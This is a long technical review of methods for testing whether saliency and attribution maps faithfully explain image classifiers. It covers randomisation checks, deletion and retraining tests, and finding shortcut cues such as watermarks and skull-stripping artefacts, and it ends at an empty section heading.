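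Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only part of what an image showed determined its label. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits, and the network had to recognise which were incomplete. In another, some images contained a shape as well as a digit, and separate networks learned to name one or the other. In a third, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. After fine-tuning, a network reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same result.

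These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, but the evidence is thin because it consists of example maps for two methods, compared by eye. It also does little to help someone with an ordinary classifier and an ordinary photograph. If a random network produces the same map there, the map provides no evidence about what the trained model learned, whether the cause is the method or the task. For debugging, the test is best run on images where a suspected shortcut is separate from the main object.

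### Noise and surviving layers

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from two conflicting results. In three image classifiers, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did poorly on the cascading test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a deletion test. Binder and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so a few odd images can't explain the gap.

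One cause is that noise does well on the randomisation test. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. For independent noise, the covariance is about 0. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks also behave somewhat like noise, so part of the gradient's good result may come from its speckle. A team that tuned a method to do well on this test might end up choosing the noisiest settings.

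The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers working. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues derive the probability that a group of weakly active neurons outweighs a strongly active one when the next layer's weights are random. If the groups are the same size, one is ten times as active, and the more active group's total contribution is positive, the probability is about 3%.

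Randomising a single layer barely changes some networks. ResNet-34, like a transformer, has residual connections, so much of the signal can bypass any one layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. An LRP map also stayed almost the same, which was appropriate because the model had changed little.

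They argue convincingly that the similarity score can show whether randomisation affects the map, but cannot rank methods. This does not refute the case against guided backpropagation, however, because Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in its maps even when every weight was random and no trained lower layers remained. Guided backpropagation may do well on the deletion test simply because blurring an object's outline harms almost any classifier.

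### The revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) first reversed the order, randomising layers from the bottom up. In either order, the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers fell to chance after the first step. But the maps changed faster from the bottom up, and maps from methods that had seemed almost unaffected, including guided backpropagation, now changed more.

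They then proposed two new tests. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. Averaging made the gradient methods look considerably worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. Yet the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging can remove therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

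Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy of the bins, and measures the relative increase after full randomisation:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

In an example with four bins, a trained model's map might have 70% of its scores in one bin and 10% in each of the others, for an entropy of 0.94. If a random model's map spreads its scores evenly, its entropy is 1.39 and the result is 0.47. A positive result means that the random model's map is more disordered, as it should be. But the bins ignore position, so if the same scores moved from the dog in an image to the sofa, the result would be 0 even though the map now highlighted a different object.

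The new tests also rank the methods differently, with guided backpropagation above the plain gradient on efficient MPRT. A control map of random numbers should always score lowest, but LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes scored slightly below it. Hedström and colleagues rated the tests for consistency, with 1 as a perfect score. Each new test beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but all the ratings lay between about 0.52 and 0.74. The improvements are modest, and the tests still can't rank methods reliably.

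The maps from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues say that every method passes if the test is read as yes or no. This conflicts with the earlier report that guided backpropagation maps did not change. It also shows that the yes-or-no reading is weak, because almost any method passes if the slightest change counts.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures how much of a map remains after every layer is randomised. LRP with the ε-rule kept a rank correlation of 0.341 with the original map on VGG-16, ignoring sign, and an LRP-type method kept 0.454 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper also finds that the routes relevance takes through the network did change as much as they should, but the final map did not show this. The failure still matters in practice because an engineer sees only the map.

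### What a pass or a failure means

The main conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues still holds despite the criticisms. Looking at a map can't show whether it depends on training, and a map that an untrained network reproduces is no use for debugging. There is still good reason to avoid guided backpropagation on ordinary classifiers. But the evidence does not support ranking the remaining methods by how much their maps change, or rejecting signed integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues call their tests a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

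A faithful map must be sensitive to the model, but that sensitivity does not guarantee that the map is right. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. For example, the plain gradient passes both, yet it assigns almost no importance to an input whose effect has levelled off, as in the curve 1 − e^(−5x). Other tests, such as deleting the highlighted parts or planting a known bug, are needed to establish that a map identifies the right evidence.

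### A short protocol

Results vary with the model and the task, so the weight test is worth running on the model in question. These steps combine the original test with its critics' corrections. The thresholds are practical judgements, not established standards.

1. **Images.** Use 50 to catch an obvious failure, and about 300 before adopting a method. Include some in which the suspected cue lies away from the main object.
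2. **Random models.** Replace every weight, confirm that accuracy has fallen to chance, and repeat with five random seeds. Explain the same class each time, because a new class could change the map by itself.
3. **Controls.** Compare the trained model's map with pure noise and with an edge detector's output. Also compare it with the trained model's map of a slightly noisy copy of the image. If those two maps already disagree, a low similarity after randomisation means nothing.
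4. **Signs.** Keep them for integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input. Use absolute values for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and positive values for Grad-CAM. If colleagues will see an unsigned picture, test the unsigned version too.
5. **Measures.** Report the rank correlation and the overlap between the top 10% of scores, which is about 10% by chance. Add SSIM for images, after dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared score. SSIM and HOG don't apply to words.
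6. **Shuffled labels.** Add this test if retraining is affordable, as it often is for a small fine-tuned model.

A method is unreliable if the random models' maps match the trained model's map about as well as the noisy copy's map does. If their similarity to the trained model's map is clearly lower than the noisy copy's but well above the noise control's, only the regions where the trained and random models' maps differ are worth investigating.

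## Measuring whether the highlighted inputs drive the output

The most direct way to check whether a map highlights the right evidence is to remove the highlighted parts of the input and run the model again.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion score, like those in the earlier table of vision transformer methods, is the area under a curve. The curve shows the class probability as the engineer removes parts of the input, starting with the highest-scored. Suppose an image has four patches and the model starts with a probability of 0.9:

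| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| In a random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. For the map's order, it is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30. A low area means the model's confidence fell as soon as the top-ranked patches were removed. The random order is an essential comparison because some models' confidence falls quickly whichever patches are removed.

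An insertion curve instead plots the probability as the patches are restored to a blank image in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.70.

The insertion and deletion curves can disagree when an image contains the same evidence twice. In a photograph of two dogs, restoring one dog may be enough to recover the label, but both must be removed before the model stops predicting it. A map that highlights only one dog would therefore score well on insertion and badly on deletion. In the segmentation tests by Sakib and colleagues, insertion also tended to favour broad maps, and a version of Grad-CAM scored better on it than region masking, which had scored best on deletion.

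The main flaw in both curves is that an image with blanked-out patches is unlike any image the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original classifier failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such images.

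### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The engineer computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the maps are good, the network's accuracy should fall further than it would if random pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting.

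On three collections of photographs, the standard methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all did worse than random removal and no better than an edge detector. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, clearly beat random removal.

However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose a watermark and an animal both predict the label, and the model relies only on the watermark. A faithful map would lead ROAR to remove the watermark, but the new network would learn to recognise the animal and stay accurate. ROAR would then score the map poorly even though it correctly identified the shortcut. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is not the one the map explains,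 and that redundant inputs can keep accuracy from dropping.

Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data has a similar problem. Only four of its 16 inputs carried information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first, as if following the worst possible map, which would rank those 12 highest. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. But all 16 inputs shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model probably relied on those 12, so the early drop in accuracy was partly genuine.

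### Realistic replacement

Retraining also lets the network use the shape or position of the removed area as a clue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the blank area still shows where it was. A retrained network can use that location to answer correctly, so the map appears to have highlighted nothing important.

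They describe this leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the damaged image, C is the correct class and M is the mask, the shape of the removed area. The left side of the equation limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The right side combines the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, the information in the mask itself, and a correction for what the mask adds to the damaged image. If the left and right cases are equally common, the mask contains 1 bit of information about the class. The remaining pixels add 0 bits, and the correction is also 0 because the mask is already visible in the damaged image. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object has been removed.

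Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes it hard to see where pixels were removed. It fills them in by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding noise. They found that retraining then made little difference to the results, so ROAD skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD's rankings of attribution methods also agree more closely between tests that remove the highest-scored pixels first and tests that remove the lowest-scored first. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this kind of filling depends on the properties of images. ROAD therefore does not carry over to other data, such as text, where a missing word can't be filled in by averaging the words around it.

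ROAD does not fix another bias, which Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrate with masks that ignore the model completely. They removed parts of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

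The rectangle does far more damage because a single missing pixel can be roughly estimated from its neighbours. Maps with large, smooth highlights therefore have an advantage. Song and colleagues confirmed this by smoothing existing maps in two ways. Smoothing adds no information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 154 of 162, though some differences were small.

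Part of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have over other methods may come from the shape of their masks, which weakens the case for them. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A fairer control than random pixels is a mask of similar shape in an unrelated place, such as one made from a different image's map.

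### Keeping the highlighted pixels

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for ROAR's poor results for attribution methods. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with negative scores stay in the image, and many of these lie on the object itself. Suppose a model's raw scores for "tiger" and "zebra" are both 0, and a patch of stripes raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. The probability of "tiger" falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so the patch gets a negative score for "tiger" even though it helps to identify one. ROAR leaves the patch in place, and the retrained network learns from it. Results from Hooker and colleagues fit this account, because the three standard methods did slightly better than random once squaring removed the signs.

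Cai and colleagues recommend testing a map by keeping its highest-scored pixels and removing the rest. If the map is good, accuracy stays high. Instead of retraining the full network, they fine-tune only the final layer on 10% of the training images, which is about 100 times faster. Because the other layers stay frozen, the result better reflects the original model. They pair this with a removal test that ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. The figures below are the area between the two accuracy curves, in percentage points, and random scores would get about 0.

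| Model and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | Not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | Not tested |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | Not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

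Integrated gradients usually comes out best in Cai and colleagues' tests, as its theory would predict, and they count this in favour of the tests. That reasoning is partly circular, since a test should be able to show that the theory is wrong. The tests also fill the removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may help it. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and found that doing so barely separated the methods.

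The Swin transformer result is more persuasive because it went against expectations. Cai and colleagues suggest that the effects of interacting inputs may cancel along the straight line from the baseline. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both gradients are 0 along the whole line, so both inputs score 0, even though setting either one to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the line avoids this exact cancellation. Integrated gradients is still a reasonable first method for a vision transformer, but this result is a good reason to add noise and run a deletion test before relying on it.

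### A breast MRI study

Choices that look like technical details can decide whether a map seems to work at all. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They drew deletion curves for 116 test samples and removed patches in four ways. The black and white fillers were far outside the range of brightness in real scans. The third filler was the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking instead leaves the image alone and stops the transformer from using the patch. Lower areas are better:

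| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (attention rollout weighted by gradients) beat the random order by 0.176. A team that tried only black patches might have discarded useful maps. The order of the top two methods differs between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence does not favour either one.

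The ranking of methods also depended on whether the maps explained one particular class. Attention weights are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues made comparable versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, which is better than averaged Grad-CAM but worse than its usual form. Averaging also changed how Grad-CAM handles negative evidence, which may explain part of its worse score. The study covers a single model that was right only 57% of the time, so its ranking of methods may not apply elsewhere, though the effect of the filler is more general.

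For debugging, it is best to run the deletion test on the original model, because a retrained one may use different evidence. The engineer should use at least two fillers or, for a transformer, attention masking and one filler. The engineer should also compare the map with a random deletion order and a mask of similar shape.

### Object outlines and planted cues

Many papers instead score a map by its overlap with a human outline of the object, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. An edge detector could get a better overlap score than a faithful map of Birchfield's white-square shortcut.

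An object's outline is more useful when it guides which pixels to remove. Sakib and colleagues removed the highest-scored 20% of pixels inside the outline, and separately the highest-scored 20% outside it, and measured how far each removal lowered the model's confidence about the object. They treat a large drop from the outside pixels as a fault called leakage. But if removing the background lowers the model's confidence, the model uses the background, and a faithful map should highlight it. Such a drop is worth investigating when debugging the model.

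Planting a cue gives a stronger test, because the engineer then knows what a correct map should show. This works only if the model has to use the cue. If the object also predicts the label, the model may ignore the cue, and a map that leaves it out would be correct. The cleanest solution is to assign labels at random and add a cue matching the new label to each image. Nothing else in the image then predicts the label, so any accuracy above chance on new images must come from the cue, and high scores outside it are mistakes in the map. If the labels have to stay as they are, the engineer can measure how much accuracy drops without the cue, as Birchfield did.

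In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in varying amounts. Their method scores concepts, such as "smiling", instead of pixels. It finds the part of the image that shows the concept, hides that part, and records the change in the model's output. The main evaluation compares these scores with the effect of blacking out the same concepts. The two calculations are almost the same, so some of the agreement comes from that similarity.

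Tokas and colleagues therefore added a second experiment. They put a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, into 0% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, the scores for real concepts should have fallen. The researchers measured the correlation between each method's average score and the accuracy the classifiers lost when the block was missing, with 1 meaning perfect tracking. Hide and Seek had correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV, an older method that looks for concepts inside the network, had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42.

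This is good evidence that Hide and Seek responds to a real change in what the model uses. It does not show that the method can find an unknown shortcut, because the block was not one of the concepts it scored. A coloured block is also compact and easy to hide, so a method that works in this case might still miss a shortcut such as lighting, which affects the whole image and which Hide and Seek can't hide.

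### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some questions can't be answered with attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

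The theorem is about local questions, such as whether the output will change if one input changes slightly. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of those small changes, as a black image usually does, and that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, as neural networks can.

An example with a single input x shows the problem. If x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0):

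| Model f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Score | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2x − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.44 |

The first two models get the same score, but only one of them changes its output when x rises to 1.1. The third model gets a score of 0, and its output changes the most.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide whether the model has a certain local behaviour. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model has that behaviour, and specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when the model has the alternative. For any such rule,

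specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. An attribution score of 0 for a watermark therefore does not prove that the model ignores it, and a positive score does not prove that increasing the input would increase the output.

The theorem covers the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image result is less directly relevant to debugging because it concerns small changes to single pixels, while an engineer usually wants to know what happens when a whole region is removed.

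All of these methods still work for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The user can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's output does not change too sharply. Testing one suspected region takes far fewer runs, because covering the region directly measures the effect of that change. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use a map to choose what to test, and to base the conclusion on the test.

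### Foundations or new methods

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, ICML, 2026) argues that researchers should settle what explanations are for before inventing more ways to produce them. The team used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's classification, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The team checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

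They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% had used feature attribution, and respondents named 16 techniques. About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either assumed faithfulness or not tested it. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that randomisation, deletion and retraining tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. They want each paper to make a claim that an experiment could refute, and to show that its automatic measures predict success at a real task.

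The best reply to Moshkovitz and colleagues is that in deep learning, useful methods came before theory. They discuss this reply and answer that rising accuracy clearly showed deep learning was progressing, while explainability has no similar measure. Their answer is convincing for explanations in general, but less so for debugging, where an engineer can measure whether a map helped them find a planted shortcut. The survey also gives the reply some support, since about 77% of respondents found explanations at least moderately helpful. But these are respondents' own impressions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

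The history of ROAR supports both testing early and agreeing on a definition first. Researchers found the leaking masks, the advantage of smooth maps and the problem with signs by running and analysing a concrete test, without waiting for an agreed definition. But a clear definition at the start would have distinguished what a dataset contains from what one model uses, a difference ROAR's critics were still working out eight years later.

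## Finding wrong reasons across a dataset

A map that passes the tests in the last two sections still explains only one decision. To find a bad decision rule, an engineer has to see what many decisions have in common, then edit some inputs to check that the model follows the rule.

### What single maps miss

An engineer who looks through maps one at a time can easily miss a rare fault. If a watermark appears in 1% of a class's images, an engineer who views 100 random maps has a 37% chance of seeing none with the watermark. One or two odd maps would also be easy to dismiss as noise.

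A fault that affects every image is hard to notice because there are no normal maps for comparison. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats mainly by the water around and below them. Water seems like reasonable evidence for a boat, so a typical map from this classifier doesn't look wrong. The fault was obvious only on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, which the classifier labelled an aeroplane.

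Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that a manual search for such cues depends on the searcher's perception and knowledge of the subject. People are therefore most likely to find the faults they already expect.

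### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues propose spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The engineer applies it to one class at a time:

1. **Compute** a map of the class score for every image in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
2. **Shrink** each map to the same small grid by adding up the scores in each cell. They used 20 × 20 cells, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
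3. **Link** each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 7 for 1,000 maps).
4. **Cluster** the maps, using the links to estimate how many groups there are and which maps belong to each.
5. **Inspect** examples from each group next to the original images, and work out what evidence they share.

The word "spectral" refers to step 4, which uses the eigenvalues of a table built from the links. Let W be a table with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. Then

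L = D − W

and λ is an eigenvalue of L if Lv = λv for some list of numbers v that aren't all zero. If a group has no links to the rest, setting v to 1 for its members and 0 for all other maps gives Lv = 0. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of completely separate groups.

Suppose maps A, B and C are all linked to each other, and D and E are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. If C and D are also linked, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two loosely connected groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this jump the eigengap. They use a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of images.

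A class with a large eigengap is worth inspecting, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault, because a model may have several good ways to recognise a horse. Conversely, if every map in a class shares the same fault, the maps may form a single group with no early gap, so the engineer should inspect the largest group too.

### The horse watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in each region of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs. Their average precision on horses was almost the same (80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network), so nothing in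 the scores suggested a problem.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, which had a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this watermark, and many of those came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing this.

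The team first saw the problem in individual maps. SpRAy then found it with no prior information about what to look for, by sorting the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the remaining two, it relied on the watermark, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. The watermark probably formed two groups because it fell in different cells of the shrunken maps. This suggests that SpRAy may not group a cue at all if its position varies from image to image. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the watermarked ones.

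To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They then pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a sports car in a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Pasting is the more convincing test because removing a watermark might lower a score just by damaging the image, but damage would not explain why the classifier labelled a car as a horse.

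### Confirming every finding with an edit

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. The network needs square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the top and bottom, so the padding formed smooth blue strips. The team found a small group of aeroplane images whose maps highlighted these strips. Averaging the maps over the class would have hidden this, because most of the network's evidence for aeroplanes was on the aeroplanes.

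They tested the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most. Sky-blue strips lowered it much less, which suggests the network was responding to the smooth blue area and not just to any change in the image. On photographs of other objects, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score.

Editing photographs is a better test of what a classifier relies on than comparing existing ones, which may differ in several ways at once. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but these photographs also tended to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Either the hurdles or the view of the horse could therefore explain the difference. Painting out the hurdles would show whether each classifier relied on them.

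If a group of maps suggests that the model relies on a suspicious cue, that is only a hypothesis until an edit confirms it. The engineer can test it by removing the cue from images that have it and adding it to images of other classes. An edit of similar size that does not involve the cue serves as a control. Filtering can serve the same purpose for sound, as it did for the music classifiers that relied on inaudible frequencies.

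A few striking examples are not enough either, so the engineer should report how often the edit works. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Among images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to other classes, the score is the share that switch to the suspected class when the cue is added. If pasting in a watermark changes the model's prediction to "horse" for 180 of 200 such photographs, the score is 0.9. In their experiments, they count a model as relying on the cue if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class.

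### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

Medical models are especially prone to shortcuts because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays.

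Software that prepares medical images can also create a cue. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied a common step that removes the skull and other tissue around the brain from a scan. They used 990 MRI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data, so the networks could not succeed by recognising individuals.

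They trained the same small network on several versions of the scans. In some versions, they made every point either black or white, depending on whether its brightness was above a threshold. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter, where the disease also causes changes. The table gives average accuracy on test scans:

| Version of the scan | With skull | Without skull |
|---|---|---|
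| Original brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by more than 10 points compared with the original scans. Also removing the brain's internal texture had little or no effect on accuracy. The LRP maps for the skull-stripped scans mainly highlighted the edge of the brain, where skull-stripping had created a sharp boundary. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a shortcut.

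The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than in the horse case. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume to help diagnose it, so the outline, unlike a watermark on a horse photo, contains real evidence about the answer. The accuracy figures also come from separate networks, one trained on each version, which raises the same problem as ROAR. They show that outlines are enough to reach this accuracy, but not that the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans used only the outline. A more direct test would be to give that network the same brain with a slightly wider or narrower cut around it. If the diagnosis changed, the network would be relying on where the software made the cut.

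### Four planted faults

Real cases can't show how often maps miss a fault, because nobody knows how many faults there are. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted four kinds of fault and tested 15 attribution methods on them. For the first two kinds, they used a network that distinguished birds from dogs.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the maps showed |
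|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods clearly highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | Maps of mislabelled images looked much as they did with correct labels |
| Lost training | Randomised the weights, as in the cascading test | Guided backpropagation again barely changed, and neither did several similar methods |
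| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | Maps often looked like those of a model trained on clothing |

The network had certainly learned the shortcut, since it scored 97% at telling sky from bamboo in pictures with no animals. The result for wrong labels may not reflect a flaw in the maps. The network matched only 93.2% of its training labels, so it may not have learned many of the wrong ones. If it still classified a mislabelled dog as a dog, the map for that image should look the same as before.

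For unfamiliar inputs, the choice of similarity measure mattered, as it did in the randomisation tests. The gradient maps of a model trained on clothing and one trained on digits had a structural similarity of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. A person comparing the maps would probably think the two models were using similar evidence, even though the pixel rankings were unrelated.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the breed the model predicted and a map made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the three methods, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, 2, 2 and 3 for one with a shortcut, and 1, 2 and 1 for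 one trained on wrong labels.

Participants rejected the models with the other three faults mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and made little use of the maps. They were less sure about the model with the shortcut. Most said its map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. This is discouraging because a shortcut can leave the predictions looking right. The researchers note that people who know less about a subject than these participants knew about dogs may depend more on maps.

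### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

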